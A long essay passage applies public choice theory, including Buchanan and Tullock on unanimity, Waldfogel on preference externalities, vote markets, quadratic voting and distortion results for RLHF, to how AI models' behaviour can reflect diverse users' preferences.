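High voting thresholds favour whatever is already in place. In his foreword to *The Calculus of Consent*, Robert Tollison recalls that some early reviewers thought the book's emphasis on unanimity was conservative for this reason. If 79 out of 100 people want to relax a limit and the other 21 can block them, the 21 appear to control the outcome.

Buchanan and Tullock replied that blocking a decision is different from making one. They imagined 100 people on a hayride who come to a fork in the road, where 74 want to go right and 26 want to go left. Under a rule that requires 75 votes, the wagon stops until they find a compromise. The 26 can block the right turn, but they don't rule the group, because they can't make everyone go left. In the same way, 21 opponents of a change can keep a hard limit, but they cannot impose a new one or remove another.

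Buchanan and Tullock also denied that a voting rule that requires wide agreement must stop worthwhile change. If a change benefits its supporters more than it harms its opponents, the supporters can offer the opponents something in return, and with enough time everyone can agree. *The Calculus of Consent* calls agreement the only real measure of improvement. For example, security researchers who want a model's help in finding software flaws might win over anxious voters by accepting identity checks and a record of every request, an offer that a plain yes-or-no vote on limiting that help would not have produced.

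This reply is persuasive when one can bargain with the opponents and the starting point is tolerable, but it is much weaker when the starting point is itself the problem. Suppose the model has no limit on fraud and the group needs unanimity to add one. A fraudster among the hundred can then block the change, and the others would have to buy his consent. Buchanan and Tullock accepted this kind of payment for the smoking factory, where the residents could pay taxes to compensate the owners for the cost of cleaner equipment, but few people would think a fraudster deserved compensation.

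Buchanan and Tullock suggest an answer elsewhere in the book. They wrote that a potential thief will support laws against theft because he wants his own property protected and accepts that the law may one day punish him. A fraudster might support a limit on fraud for the same reason, as long as he chooses before he knows how the rule will affect him. But someone who already makes his living from scams does know, and Buchanan and Tullock conceded that their account fails when people can predict that they will always be on the same side of a rule.

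The experiment in which members of the public voted on principles for Anthropic's model shows how much the starting point matters. The list began empty, and adding a statement required broad support in both opinion groups, which made it harder to add a prohibition. If the list had begun with Anthropic's existing rules, the same threshold would have made it harder to remove one. So before a market or a voting rule can operate, someone has to decide whether users start with a right to the model's help or outsiders start with a right to its refusal.

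## Does competition supply the AI that each user wants?

Whatever rights users start with, they can buy only the assistants that someone sells. Buchanan expected markets to offer plenty of choice, because people can usually buy a little more of one thing and a little less of another. Someone who wants more coffee gives up some tea. If everyone wants more coffee, producers move some land and labour from tea to coffee and keep growing both. The options on a ballot more often exclude one another, and he doubted that counting votes proportionally would change this in most cases. For example, a town that splits 60 to 40 between a bridge and a tunnel cannot build 60% of one and 40% of the other.

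A user can divide her time among several AI assistants, for example by taking her essays to a blunt one and her worries to a warm one. But she cannot choose each assistant's traits separately. If the blunt assistant also refuses to discuss medicines, she cannot get a version of it that is equally blunt without those refusals.

Production must also be divisible, and Buchanan conceded that it often is not, so a product can disappear when too few people buy it. Even if the people who wanted it only regret its loss and are not coerced, they still go without it.

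### When too few people share a taste

In *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), the American economist Joel Waldfogel argued that in many markets, what a buyer can get depends on what other buyers want. He said this happens when a product has high fixed costs, which do not depend on how many people use it, and groups of buyers want different things. Someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food will find it only if enough of her neighbours want it too, because a restaurant has to pay rent however few people eat there. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, Waldfogel said this undermines Friedman's sharp distinction between markets and collective choice.

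A buyer can even lose a product they already have when people with different tastes join the market. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) illustrates this with a hypothetical town where a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay open. Five people eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will eat apples, so an apple seller can stay open by serving all ten. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, leaving the apple seller with five. The apple seller closes, and the apple eaters go without fruit.

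Waldfogel looked for this effect in 246 local American radio markets in 1997. A radio station costs the same to run however many people listen, and black and white Americans mostly listened to different stations. The formats with mainly black audiences drew 61% of black listeners and only about 3% of white listeners. Waldfogel estimated how the number of stations aimed at each group changed with the population:

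| Change in the market | Black-targeted stations | White-targeted stations |
|---|---|---|
| A million more black residents | +6.9 | −12.8 |
| A million more white residents | −0.6 | +4.6 |

A million is a very large change, since the black population averaged only 190,000 in the 100 markets with separate figures for black listeners. The estimates imply that an extra 100,000 black residents would mean about 0.7 more black-targeted stations and 1.3 fewer white-targeted ones. Waldfogel's explanation is that black listeners had been keeping some white-targeted stations in business. In markets with no black-targeted stations, all black listeners used white-targeted ones, but in markets with four or more, only about a third did. White listeners lost some variety, but every market had at least seven stations aimed at them.

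The gains within each group are better established than the losses across groups. The journal version, Waldfogel (2003), says only that the effects across groups are much smaller and "nonmonotonic", meaning that they do not always run in the same direction. A station for a few listeners also costs as much as a station for many. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* points out that greater variety for majorities does not by itself show that the market is biased against minorities.

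### The hundred users when each version has a cost

The invented example of a hundred users assumed that all three styles of assistant were on sale. Now suppose that each version costs its provider a fixed amount every month, and that a provider withdraws if it cannot cover this amount. Each user will pay 1 a month for her first or second choice and nothing for her last. All styles sell at the same price, so she buys the available one she ranks highest, unless only her last choice is left.

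The blunt style (A) earns 45, the warm style (B) earns 35 and the cautious style (C) earns 20. If a version costs 30, C closes and its 20 users move to A, their second choice. A then has 65 users and B has 35, so both survive. Eighty users get their first choice and 20 get their second, which is better than any single shared style could achieve.

If a version costs 50, only one can survive at a time. Suppose A and B are both on sale. A has 65 customers and B has 35, so B closes. The 35 people who liked B best rank A last, so they buy nothing. A provider can now bring in C, which attracts those 35 as well as the 20 who like it best. C has 55 customers and A is left with 45, so A closes. The 45 who liked A best will not pay for C, but they will pay for B. When B returns, it takes 80 customers, and C, left with 20, closes. Then A returns and takes 65 customers, leaving B with 35, and the sequence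 starts again. The customers split as the voters did in the pairwise votes, so entry and exit repeat the majority cycle.

Other costs give other results:

| Monthly cost of a version | Styles that survive | The 45 get | The 35 get | The 20 get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A, B and C | first choice | first choice | first choice |
| 30 | A and B | first choice | first choice | second choice |
| 40 | A and C | first choice | second choice | first choice |
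| 50 | one at a time, in rotation | changes | changes | changes |
| 60 | A | first choice | nothing | second choice |
| 70 | B | second choice | first choice | nothing |

The smallest group does not always lose, because the outcome depends on people's second choices as well as on the size of each group. At a cost of 40, the group of 20 keeps the cautious assistant because the group of 35 is willing to use it too. The group of 35 loses the warm assistant because the group of 20 would never pay for it.

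A real provider could also cut its price when it loses customers, or it might never enter the market if it expects a rival to displace it. Providers would therefore not necessarily keep displacing one another forever. Either response changes which users get the AI they want, but neither guarantees that every user does.

### What a new version of an AI costs

The cost of a new version of a model depends on what is changed. Pretraining, the first stage, uses enormous amounts of text and is the most expensive. Fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained model with far less data. An instruction, such as a paragraph telling the model to be blunt, is the cheapest change. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a paper on how much AI models' answers resemble one another. They describe changes made when someone uses a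 model as cheap, immediate and open to anyone, and changes in training as slow, expensive and open only to developers.

Bluntness, warmth and caution depend mostly on the instructions a model is given, so one pretrained model can serve all hundred users, and each style probably costs well below the 20 at which all three survive. Cheaper customisation is one of the two remedies Waldfogel suggested. The other is a larger market, and AI providers already sell across much of the world.

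Other differences cost more to supply. How well a model answers in a language with few speakers depends on its training, and a paragraph of instructions cannot make up for gaps in it. A user who wants a different hard limit needs another model or a provider willing to alter the existing one. The provider would then have to test the altered version for dangerous behaviour, which costs the same for a thousand users as for a million. Users who need unusual knowledge or limits are therefore less likely to get the AI they want than users who want an unusual tone.

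A product can also become less suited to its existing customers as its market grows. Waldfogel gives the example of Hollywood, which made more action films because they sell well abroad, disappointing some Americans who liked films with more dialogue. An AI provider that gains millions of new users may likewise change its default behavior to suit them, although existing users may be able to undo the change with a setting or a request.

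### When providers have aims of their own

A provider may be able to offer a good version cheaply and still prefer not to. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether competition can serve a user well even when no provider shares her aims. Their example is a doctor who consults several AI assistants about treatments, each provided by a different drug company. Each company would like the patient to get the best treatment, other things being equal, but would also like the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

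Suppose two companies each sell a drug, and only one of the drugs is right for a patient. The doctor's payoff is 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each company's payoff is the same as hers, plus 0.5 if she prescribes its drug. When she chooses correctly, one company gets 1.5 and the other gets 1, for an average of 1.25. When she chooses wrongly, they get 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.25. The average is always 0.25 more than the doctor's payoff, so the companies' biases cancel out. Collina and colleagues assume more generally that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs matches the user's, apart from a constant and a small error.

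In the simplest version of their game, each provider first commits to a rule for how its assistant will converse. The doctor evaluates all the assistants and signs up with the one that serves her best. She then prescribes, and everyone's payoff depends on her prescription. A set of rules is a Nash equilibrium if no provider can gain by changing only its own rule.

Suppose the doctor were doing badly in an equilibrium. Either company could attract her by offering an honest assistant, which would raise both her payoff and the companies' average payoff. At least one company would then gain by making that offer, but in an equilibrium no company can gain by changing its rule. Competition therefore gives the doctor about the same payoff as a perfectly aligned assistant would, even though neither company aims for this.

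### Why personalisation matters with many users

With many users, a provider might want to help one and mislead another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, compare two versions of the game. In the personalised game, a provider can commit to a different rule for each user, and each user sees only the rules meant for her. This represents chatbots that remember their users or build profiles of them. In the anonymous game, each provider has one public rule for everybody, as with an open-weight model. (The game leaves out the possibility that users retrain what they download.)

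Their "weak market alignment" condition has two parts. Let F(j,i) measure how much provider j likes what user i does. First, each provider's payoff must split into a separate piece for each user:

payoff of provider j = λ(j,1) F(j,1) + λ(j,2) F(j,2) + … + a constant.

Second, each user's payoff must be a weighted sum of the providers' pieces for that user:

payoff of user i = w(1,i) F(1,i) + w(2,i) F(2,i) + … + a constant.

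The weight λ(j,i) is how much provider j cares about user i's action, and w(j,i) is how closely the user's interests align with that provider's. No weight can be negative, and a provider with a positive weight in a user's sum must also care about her action. The equations need to hold only approximately, and only for some group of providers in the market.

"Strong market alignment" requires each provider's payoff to be a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, again with no negative weights, and at least one provider must give each user some weight. A provider that meets this condition exactly never gains from a user's loss in itself, though it can under the weak condition.

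Collina and colleagues prove that in the personalised game, weak market alignment protects every user in every equilibrium. Their benchmark for each user is a perfectly aligned assistant that has only the information the providers share. The proof begins by supposing that one user, Ana, gets less than her benchmark:

1. Any provider in the group could offer Ana the benchmark assistant, and she would switch to it.
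2. Nobody else would notice, because other users see only their own rules. The provider's payoff could change only through Ana's piece.
3. In equilibrium no provider gains by making this offer, so Ana's piece cannot be larger for any of them under the benchmark assistant.
4. Ana's payoff is a weighted sum of those pieces, so it cannot be larger either. That contradicts the supposition that she was getting less than the benchmark.

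If the equations hold only approximately, Ana may fall short of the benchmark by up to 2ε + 2δμ. Here ε is the largest error in the users' equation, δ is the largest error in the providers' equation, and μ is the total of w/λ for Ana over the providers included in her sum. The guarantee becomes weak if the providers whose interests match hers barely care what she does.

Step 2 fails in the anonymous game, and Collina and colleagues construct a case with two providers and two users in which both users stay ignorant. For example, suppose two rival shopkeepers are each looking for the best of 20 suppliers. A shopkeeper gets 1 for choosing the best supplier, 0 for a wrong choice, and 0.1 for keeping her present supplier. A blind guess is worth 1/20, or 0.05, on average, so without advice both keep their present suppliers. The two AI providers know which supplier is best, but each has a favourite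 shop. A provider gets 0.25 if its favourite finds the best supplier and 0.75 if the rival shop keeps its present one.

If both providers say nothing useful, each gets a payoff of 0.75. If one reveals the answer publicly, both shopkeepers learn it and that provider's payoff drops to 0.25. Neither provider will reveal it, so each shopkeeper gets 0.1 when she could have had 1.

With personalised rules, each provider can give the answer only to its favourite shopkeeper. Both shopkeepers then learn the answer and get 1, while each provider gets 0.25. Both providers would prefer to go back to saying nothing, but neither can bring that about alone, because the other would keep informing its own favourite. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older result in economics, in which firms that can set a separate price for each customer lose their profits to competition.

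The shared rule makes the bad outcome possible but not certain. Both providers publishing the answer is also an equilibrium, because neither would gain by being the only one to withhold it. Strong market alignment rules out the bad equilibrium when each provider can reveal everything it knows. An anonymous assistant can still recover some personalisation by asking users in its first message what kind of user they are. Collina and colleagues show that users would have no reason to lie if each answer led to the rule that best suited that kind of user.

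Newcomers can hurt existing users in the anonymous game, as the banana eaters hurt the apple eaters. In one example, a provider tells its only user everything. When a second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, it tells neither of them anything, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. In the personalised game, the original users keep their guarantee no matter who joins.

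### How well real models fit the theory

Collina and colleagues tested their two conditions on OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions with answers from demographic groups and language models. The groups represented users, and the models represented providers. A group's payoff from an answer was the share of its members who chose it, and a model's payoff was the probability it assigned to that answer.

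For the weak condition, the researchers looked for the weighted mix of models that came closest to each group's answers. These mixes fitted substantially better than the best single model or a simple average. The fit improved as the researchers added models, though by less each time. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match.

The strong condition fitted less well, with errors about 30% to 40% larger. It also requires each group to get a reasonable weight from at least one provider, because the possible shortfall is twice the error divided by the largest weight any provider gives that group. For the worst-covered political group, this division multiplied the error by about 7 with the best single model and by more than 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two models greatly reduced this factor. But even with a factor of 7, an error of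 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 means the group could fall short by 2 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.7.

These results are encouraging about the variety of opinions among models, but they provide little evidence about whether competition works. The models answered surveys rather than competing for users, and a model's answer to a question about the economy does not show what its provider wants users to do. Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured average errors, while their theorems require a limit on the largest error.

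The theorems also make the strong assumption that a user can work out which assistant serves her best across all the questions she cares about. The doctor may never be able to do this, since a patient who recovers on one drug might have recovered faster on another. If she cannot recognise the honest assistant, a company that offers it may not win her over, and the proof no longer works.

Providers must also keep to the rules that users evaluated. Collina and colleagues justify this by the time and investment needed to train a new model. That is reasonable for pretraining but much less so for instructions, which a provider can rewrite in an afternoon. Because a provider can rewrite instructions so easily, it can offer many versions, but it can also change a version after users have chosen it.

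The game also leaves out fixed costs. Its providers can make a separate rule for every user at no expense, so no user loses out as the 20 did when their favourite closed. The guarantee covers every user who meets the condition, whatever she wants. If the man who defrauds pensioners met it, competition would supply him with an assistant ideally suited to fraud.

### How different the available models are

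Competition among providers helps users less if their models behave alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected answers from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

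Those figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that answers picked at random from its whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs respond to different requests and would differ whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison by pairing answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the main threshold in *Artificial Hivemind*. The pairs behind the original figures passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some similarity remains after this correction. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also repeat one another.

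Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, while others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle. Of the 12 topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers. When they reworded the request to encourage variety, the answers became measurably more diverse. A user who simply asks for a metaphor about time will therefore probably get a river from any of the three companies, but asking for something unusual improves the chance of getting it.

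Both studies measured the content of short texts. The theory of competition depends on differences in what models refuse to do and whose interests they favour, which neither study measured. Two models could write the same motto and disagree about euthanasia. Collina and colleagues suggest that even if every provider tried and failed to give the user what she wants, a mix of many models could come close, because the models would err in different directions. Jiang and colleagues list shared training data and training on text from other models as possible causes of the similarity they found. Either could make models err in the same direction. If every medical assistant had learned to favour drugs over exercise, any weighted average of them would favour drugs too, and the doctor would not get better advice by switching between them.

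## Which mechanism registers how strongly people care?

The hundred users ranked three styles, but their rankings don't show how much each user cares about the choice. Suppose the cautious style is unavailable and the whole group must share either A, the blunt assistant, or B, the warm one. As before, 65 users prefer A and 35 prefer B. Each of the 65 would gain 2 units of benefit from getting A instead of B, because warmth mildly annoys them. Each of the 35 would gain 10 units from getting B instead of A, because harsh criticism stops them working. A vote picks A, which yields 65 × 2 = 130 units, although B would have yielded 35 × 10 = 350.

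In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the American political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense if a minority wants its option much more strongly than the majority wants the opposite. He doubted that procedural rules could solve this problem of intensity. A high voting threshold, for example, lets a minority block a change whether its members are desperate to stop it or only slightly against it.

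The totals of 130 and 350 are meaningful only if one person's units of benefit can be compared with another's. Many economists have objected that nobody can measure how they compare. But without some comparison, we have no basis for saying that the vote produced a bad result. People also make rough comparisons all the time, for instance when they give up a seat to someone who needs it more.

### Strong preferences and small incomes

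In a market, people can offer more money for things they want more. If a unit of benefit is worth one unit of money to everyone, the 35 people who prefer B would pay up to 350 in total for it, and the 65 who prefer A would pay up to 130. If each version cost 200 to make, a provider could cover the cost of B but not of A. So a small group with a strong preference can sometimes keep a product on sale, if the seller can charge its members enough.

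Now suppose the 35 are poor and can pay only 3 each. They still gain 10 units each from B, but their combined offer is only 105, against the other group's 130, so A wins again. Intensity is how much a person prefers one option to another. Willingness to pay is the most money she would give to get the option she prefers, which also depends on her wealth. A market registers only willingness to pay, so it reflects intensity well among people with similar incomes and badly between rich and poor.

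Buchanan thought that markets were unacceptable most often because of unequal power, but he treated that as a separate problem from the choice of mechanism. He argued that if a society can redistribute income first, voting loses its apparent advantage on this point. In the example, a transfer that let the 35 offer 10 each would raise their total to 350, and the market would then pick B.

He also recognised limits to this argument. People have to vote on whether and how much to redistribute, and they need to judge that question by different values from the ones that guide their shopping. He conceded that in many real situations nobody can change the distribution of power separately. The intensity problem can also return in the vote on redistribution, since the 65 could refuse the transfer however badly the 35 needed it.

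An AI provider cannot redistribute income, but it can offer a free version or charge less in poorer countries. This lets more people use the product but doesn't give them equal influence over it. If the provider weighs users' preferences by the revenue they bring in, a user who pays a quarter of the full price has a quarter of the influence of one who pays in full.

### What a subscription reveals

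A provider learns even less from a flat subscription than it would from separate offers for A and B. Someone who pays 20 a month shows that the whole bundle of knowledge, speed, tone and refusals is worth at least 20 to her. She may love the tone, or she may put up with it because the assistant is good at programming.

Cancellations can be misleading too. Suppose an assistant with a warm default costs 20 a month. Maya values the warm version at 100 and a blunt one at 50. Tom values the warm version at 22 and the blunt one at 19. If the provider makes the assistant blunt, Tom cancels. He loses only 2, because he was paying 20 for something worth 22 to him. Maya stays and loses 50. A provider that looks only at cancellations will conclude that Tom cared and Maya didn't. The users who cancel are mainly those who were already close to leaving, and the users who depend most on an assistant may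 be the least likely to go.

Operators often pay by usage, which has a similar weakness. Their spending shows how much work they give a model, but not which of its traits they would pay to keep. People who use a free version show only that they find it worth their time.

A provider could learn more by selling a behaviour separately. If it charged an extra 3 a month for warmth, it would know that every buyer valued warmth at 3 or more. But because a warm tone costs the provider almost nothing, the charge would needlessly exclude people who value it at 2, and competition would tend to push the price towards zero. Nearly everyone who wanted warmth would then take it, whether they cared a little or a lot.

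### Asking people how much they care

A provider could instead ask people to score the options. OpenAI similarly had participants rate criteria for good answers from −10 to 10. In the example, honest scores would add up to 130 for A and 350 for B. But if the provider simply adds the scores, each of the 65 can report 10 instead of 2, which raises A's total to 650. The 35 are already reporting the maximum and cannot raise their scores, so the majority wins again.

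*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) looks for procedures that are "strategyproof", meaning that nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. One solution is to keep only the direction of each person's preference on each question and then take a vote. This makes exaggeration pointless, but it discards information about how strongly people care.

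They also study random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows her preferences. In the example it would choose A 65% of the time and B 35% of the time. The expected benefit is 0.65 × 130 + 0.35 × 350 = 207, which is better than the majority vote's 130 but far below the 350 from always choosing B. No participant has a reason to lie, since her report matters only if she is chosen. The intense minority sometimes gets its way, but its chance depends on its size and would still be 35% if its members barely cared.

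### Buying and selling votes

People are less tempted to exaggerate if it costs them something, and the simplest way to arrange that is to let them trade votes. In the example, the 35 need 16 more votes to reach 51. A member of the majority loses 2 if B wins, so suppose she would sell her vote for 2.5. Sixteen votes would then cost 40, or a little over 1 for each of the 35, who would each gain 10 if B wins.

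But the deal may never happen, because each of the 35 would prefer the others to pay, and none would spend 40 alone to gain 10. If it happens, the 49 members of the majority who didn't sell their votes lose 2 each without compensation. Selling a vote therefore has an external effect on everyone else in the group.

Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012) developed a theory of vote trading in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* and tested it in the laboratory. They divided participants into small committees, each choosing between two options. Each participant had a preferred option and a private value, the amount she would earn if that option won. Before voting, members could buy and sell votes through a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post offers and everyone can see both. The committee then decided by majority.

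In the equilibrium that Casella and colleagues describe, any trade in votes ends in dictatorship. Extra votes are of little use unless they give the buyer a majority, so the members who care most about the outcome try to buy a majority and the others sell. The researchers show that this produces less total benefit than an ordinary majority vote if the committee is large enough, or if its members don't differ greatly in how strongly they care.

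A short calculation explains why. Suppose each member of a committee of five is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others. Under majority rule each gets her preferred option with a probability of 11/16, which is 3/16 better than tossing a coin. A dictator always gets her way, which is 1/2 better than a coin toss, but the other four do no better than with the coin. Dictatorship therefore produces more total benefit only if

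(1/2) × the dictator's value > (3/16) × the sum of everyone's values.

Her value must be more than 1.9 times the average in a group of five, 2.5 times in a group of nine, and 8 times in a group of 101. A larger group makes it harder for one person's strong preference to outweigh everyone else's.

In the laboratory, votes sold for more than the theory predicts for people who are indifferent to risk, although prices fell as participants gained experience. A dislike of risk could explain the high prices, because a buyer who stops one vote short of a majority may have spent her money for nothing. The researchers supplied the money and assigned the private values, so the experiment tests how a vote market works among people with similar means. It doesn't measure the further distortion that would arise if some participants were much richer than others.

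### Making each extra vote cost more

Quadratic voting is meant to prevent one person from buying up all the influence. Each person buys votes from a central fund rather than from other voters, and v votes cost her v², so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The organiser can later share out the money equally.

Let u be the amount a voter gains if her side wins, measured in money. Let p be how much she thinks one more vote raises her side's chance of winning. If she buys v votes, her expected gain is puv and she pays v², so her net gain is

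puv − v² = (pu/2)² − (v − pu/2)².

The amount subtracted in the last term is never negative, so her net gain is largest when v = pu/2. If everyone has the same p, each person buys votes in proportion to her intensity. In the example, each of the 65 buys p votes and each of the 35 buys 5p, where p may be a small fraction. B wins with 175p votes to A's 65p, the same ratio as 350 to 130.

The cost must be the square of the number of votes for people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If each extra vote cost the same, a person would buy either none or as many as she could. If v votes cost v³, the best number would be the square root of pu/3, and a person who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes. If the 35 gained 5 each from B instead of 10, for a total of 175, B would still be the better choice, but A would win under the cubic rule, with votes in the ratio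 of about 92 to 78.

In *Quadratic Voting*, Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl (2018) argue for the method and report that the lost benefit shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. Their result assumes, among other things, that people act independently and have realistic beliefs about the effect of their votes. Critics object to both assumptions and to the use of money.

When users buy votes with money, u is their willingness to pay. If the 35 who prefer B are poor and would each pay only 3 for it, they buy 35 × 1.5p = 52.5p votes against 65p for A, and A wins. An organiser can avoid this by giving everyone an equal budget of credits that can't buy anything else. But if there is only one question, everyone who cares at all will spend their whole budget on it. With 100 credits each, every user buys ten votes, and A wins by 650 to 350.

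Credits therefore need several questions, so that spending them on one leaves fewer for the others. Suppose a provider asks about tone and privacy, and someone gains 6 from getting her preferred tone and 8 from her preferred privacy rule. If a vote is equally likely to matter on either question, she does best by spending her 100 credits on six votes for tone (36 credits) and eight for privacy (64 credits). Someone with the same budget whose gains are only 0.6 and 0.8 will buy the same votes. The provider can therefore learn which question matters more to each person, but not which person cares more overall. That is still useful if it wants to know which defaults people would trade for others.

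Collusion is a serious problem because influence is much cheaper when several people share the cost. Ten votes cost one person 100, but ten people can buy one vote each for a total of 10. A person who opens ten accounts gets the same discount, so an online poll would need to check identities. Voters can also collude without false accounts. If three members of the majority agree to consider one another's gains, each acts as if she had 6 at stake instead of 2, and buys 3p votes instead of p. If 63 of the 65 form such groups of three, their 189p votes beat the minority's 175p.

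The result also depends on everyone sharing roughly the same belief about p. If the 65 think a vote is three times as likely to matter as the 35 do, they buy 195 votes for every 175 the minority buys, and A wins. In a poll of millions of users, one vote has almost no chance of changing the result, so a person who calculated carefully would buy a tiny fraction of a vote. Those who bought more might be expressing anger or loyalty, or might have misjudged the odds.

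### How much intensity do comparisons contain?

The standard method of training on raters' picks behaves like a Borda count and also has trouble measuring how strongly people care. But picks can contain some information about intensity if people choose less consistently when they care less.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models each user with her own Bradley–Terry formula. An answer x is worth u(x) to her, a number between 0 and 1, and its score in her formula is βu(x).

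β measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. Dividing the benefits in the example by 10 makes A worth 0.2 to each of the 65 and B worth 1 to each of the 35, with the other option worth 0. If β is 1, the 65 pick A only 55% of the time, while the 35 pick B 73% of the time, so B wins about 55% of all comparisons. If β is 10, the 65 pick A 88% of the time and the 35 almost always pick B, so A wins 57% of comparisons. People who choose more reliably give less information about how strongly they feel, because mild and strong preferences produce nearly the same picks.

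Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by "distortion". They divide the average benefit of the best possible policy by that of the policy a method learns from comparisons, and take the worst case over all possible populations. (A policy can give different answers at random.) If the method picks A in the example, the ratio is 350/130, or about 2.7. They prove that when each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

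(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

once there are many possible answers. Even an unlimited number of users would not help.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. In one example, β is 10 and about 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The many weak preferences exactly balance the few strong ones, so every answer wins half its comparisons. The special answer gives about five times the average benefit of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it, so a method can only guess which answer it is.

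For large β, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is about β/2. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. This method skips the step of giving each answer a score. It searches for a policy that no rival policy would beat on average in comparisons, which may mean mixing several answers. Borda count does worse. Its distortion is at least about β for large β, and they prove an upper limit equal to the square of the formula above:

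| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit proved for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

These results also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two unnamed models and pick one. The site fits a single Bradley–Terry score to each model, so the top model may be considerably less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. A buyer who uses the leaderboard to choose a subscription is relying on votes that may not reflect strong preferences.

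Developers usually also penalise a model during training for moving too far from its starting behaviour, partly to stop it from exploiting errors in the scores. Gölz and colleagues found that with such a limit the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In their example, most comparisons involve a popular answer c that the starting model almost never gives. The limit prevents training from making c common, so the choice is effectively between answers a and b. Nearly everyone mildly prefers a to b, but a tiny minority loves b. Because of that minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does. As a result, b gets the higher score and the trained model gives b, which puts too much weight on the minority's strong preference.

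Whether this happens in practice is less clear. The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers that raters compared and those the model tends to produce. Nash learning avoids this problem in theory, since its guarantee holds with or without the limit. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses a version of RLHF that restricts how extreme the scores can be, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Distortion is also a worst-case measure, so a method with a poor guarantee can still do well on the populations it is used for.

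### Collecting more than one pick

The main limit comes from the data, which developers could improve. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong opposing views. They report that under certain conditions two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences are distributed. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly she feels.

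Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked raters how much they would pay for the better of two answers, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgments. They argue that when raters only pick the better answer, correcting a dangerous medical error counts the same as correcting a spelling mistake. The raters did not actually pay, however, and people often state larger amounts than they would spend.

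In one experiment, labellers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts chose the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on picks. In a more realistic test, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, at 52% and 51%. When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to answers with larger stated amounts, the gap widened to 57% against 53%. Training on stated amounts did worse on questions of style, at 56% against 67%. One would expect this from a method that gives up small improvements to get large ones right, though the differences in the realistic test are modest.

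The method is better at measuring how strongly one person cares about different prompts than at comparing how strongly different people care. Whitfill and Slocum put raters on a common scale by dividing each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of her own answers. This removes the effect of wealth, but also any real difference in how much people care. Suppose the amounts stated by the 65 typically vary by 2 and those stated by the 35 by 10. After rescaling, a gain of 2 for one of the 65 and a gain of 10 for one of the 35 both become 1, and A wins by 65 to 35. Whitfill and Slocum can accept this because they are trying to learn only the developer's preference and do not claim to combine the preferences of a divided public.

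Another response is to give different groups different answers, so that fewer strong and weak preferences have to compete. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group in a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. It measures each group's result against the best single policy for that group. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everybody.

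This works well if group membership predicts what people want. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. If membership doesn't predict preferences, the guarantee is no better than before. In the example, a developer that could identify the 35 would give them B and everyone else A, for a total benefit of 480, without asking how much anyone cared. The developer could not do this with a hard limit.

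## Can buyers and voters know what their choice will bring?

People can choose well only if they know what their choice will lead to. Buchanan named six differences between markets and votes, and the first was certainty. A buyer knows the direct result of her choice because she gets the assistant she picks, but a voter who knows exactly how each assistant would behave still can't tell which one the group will get.

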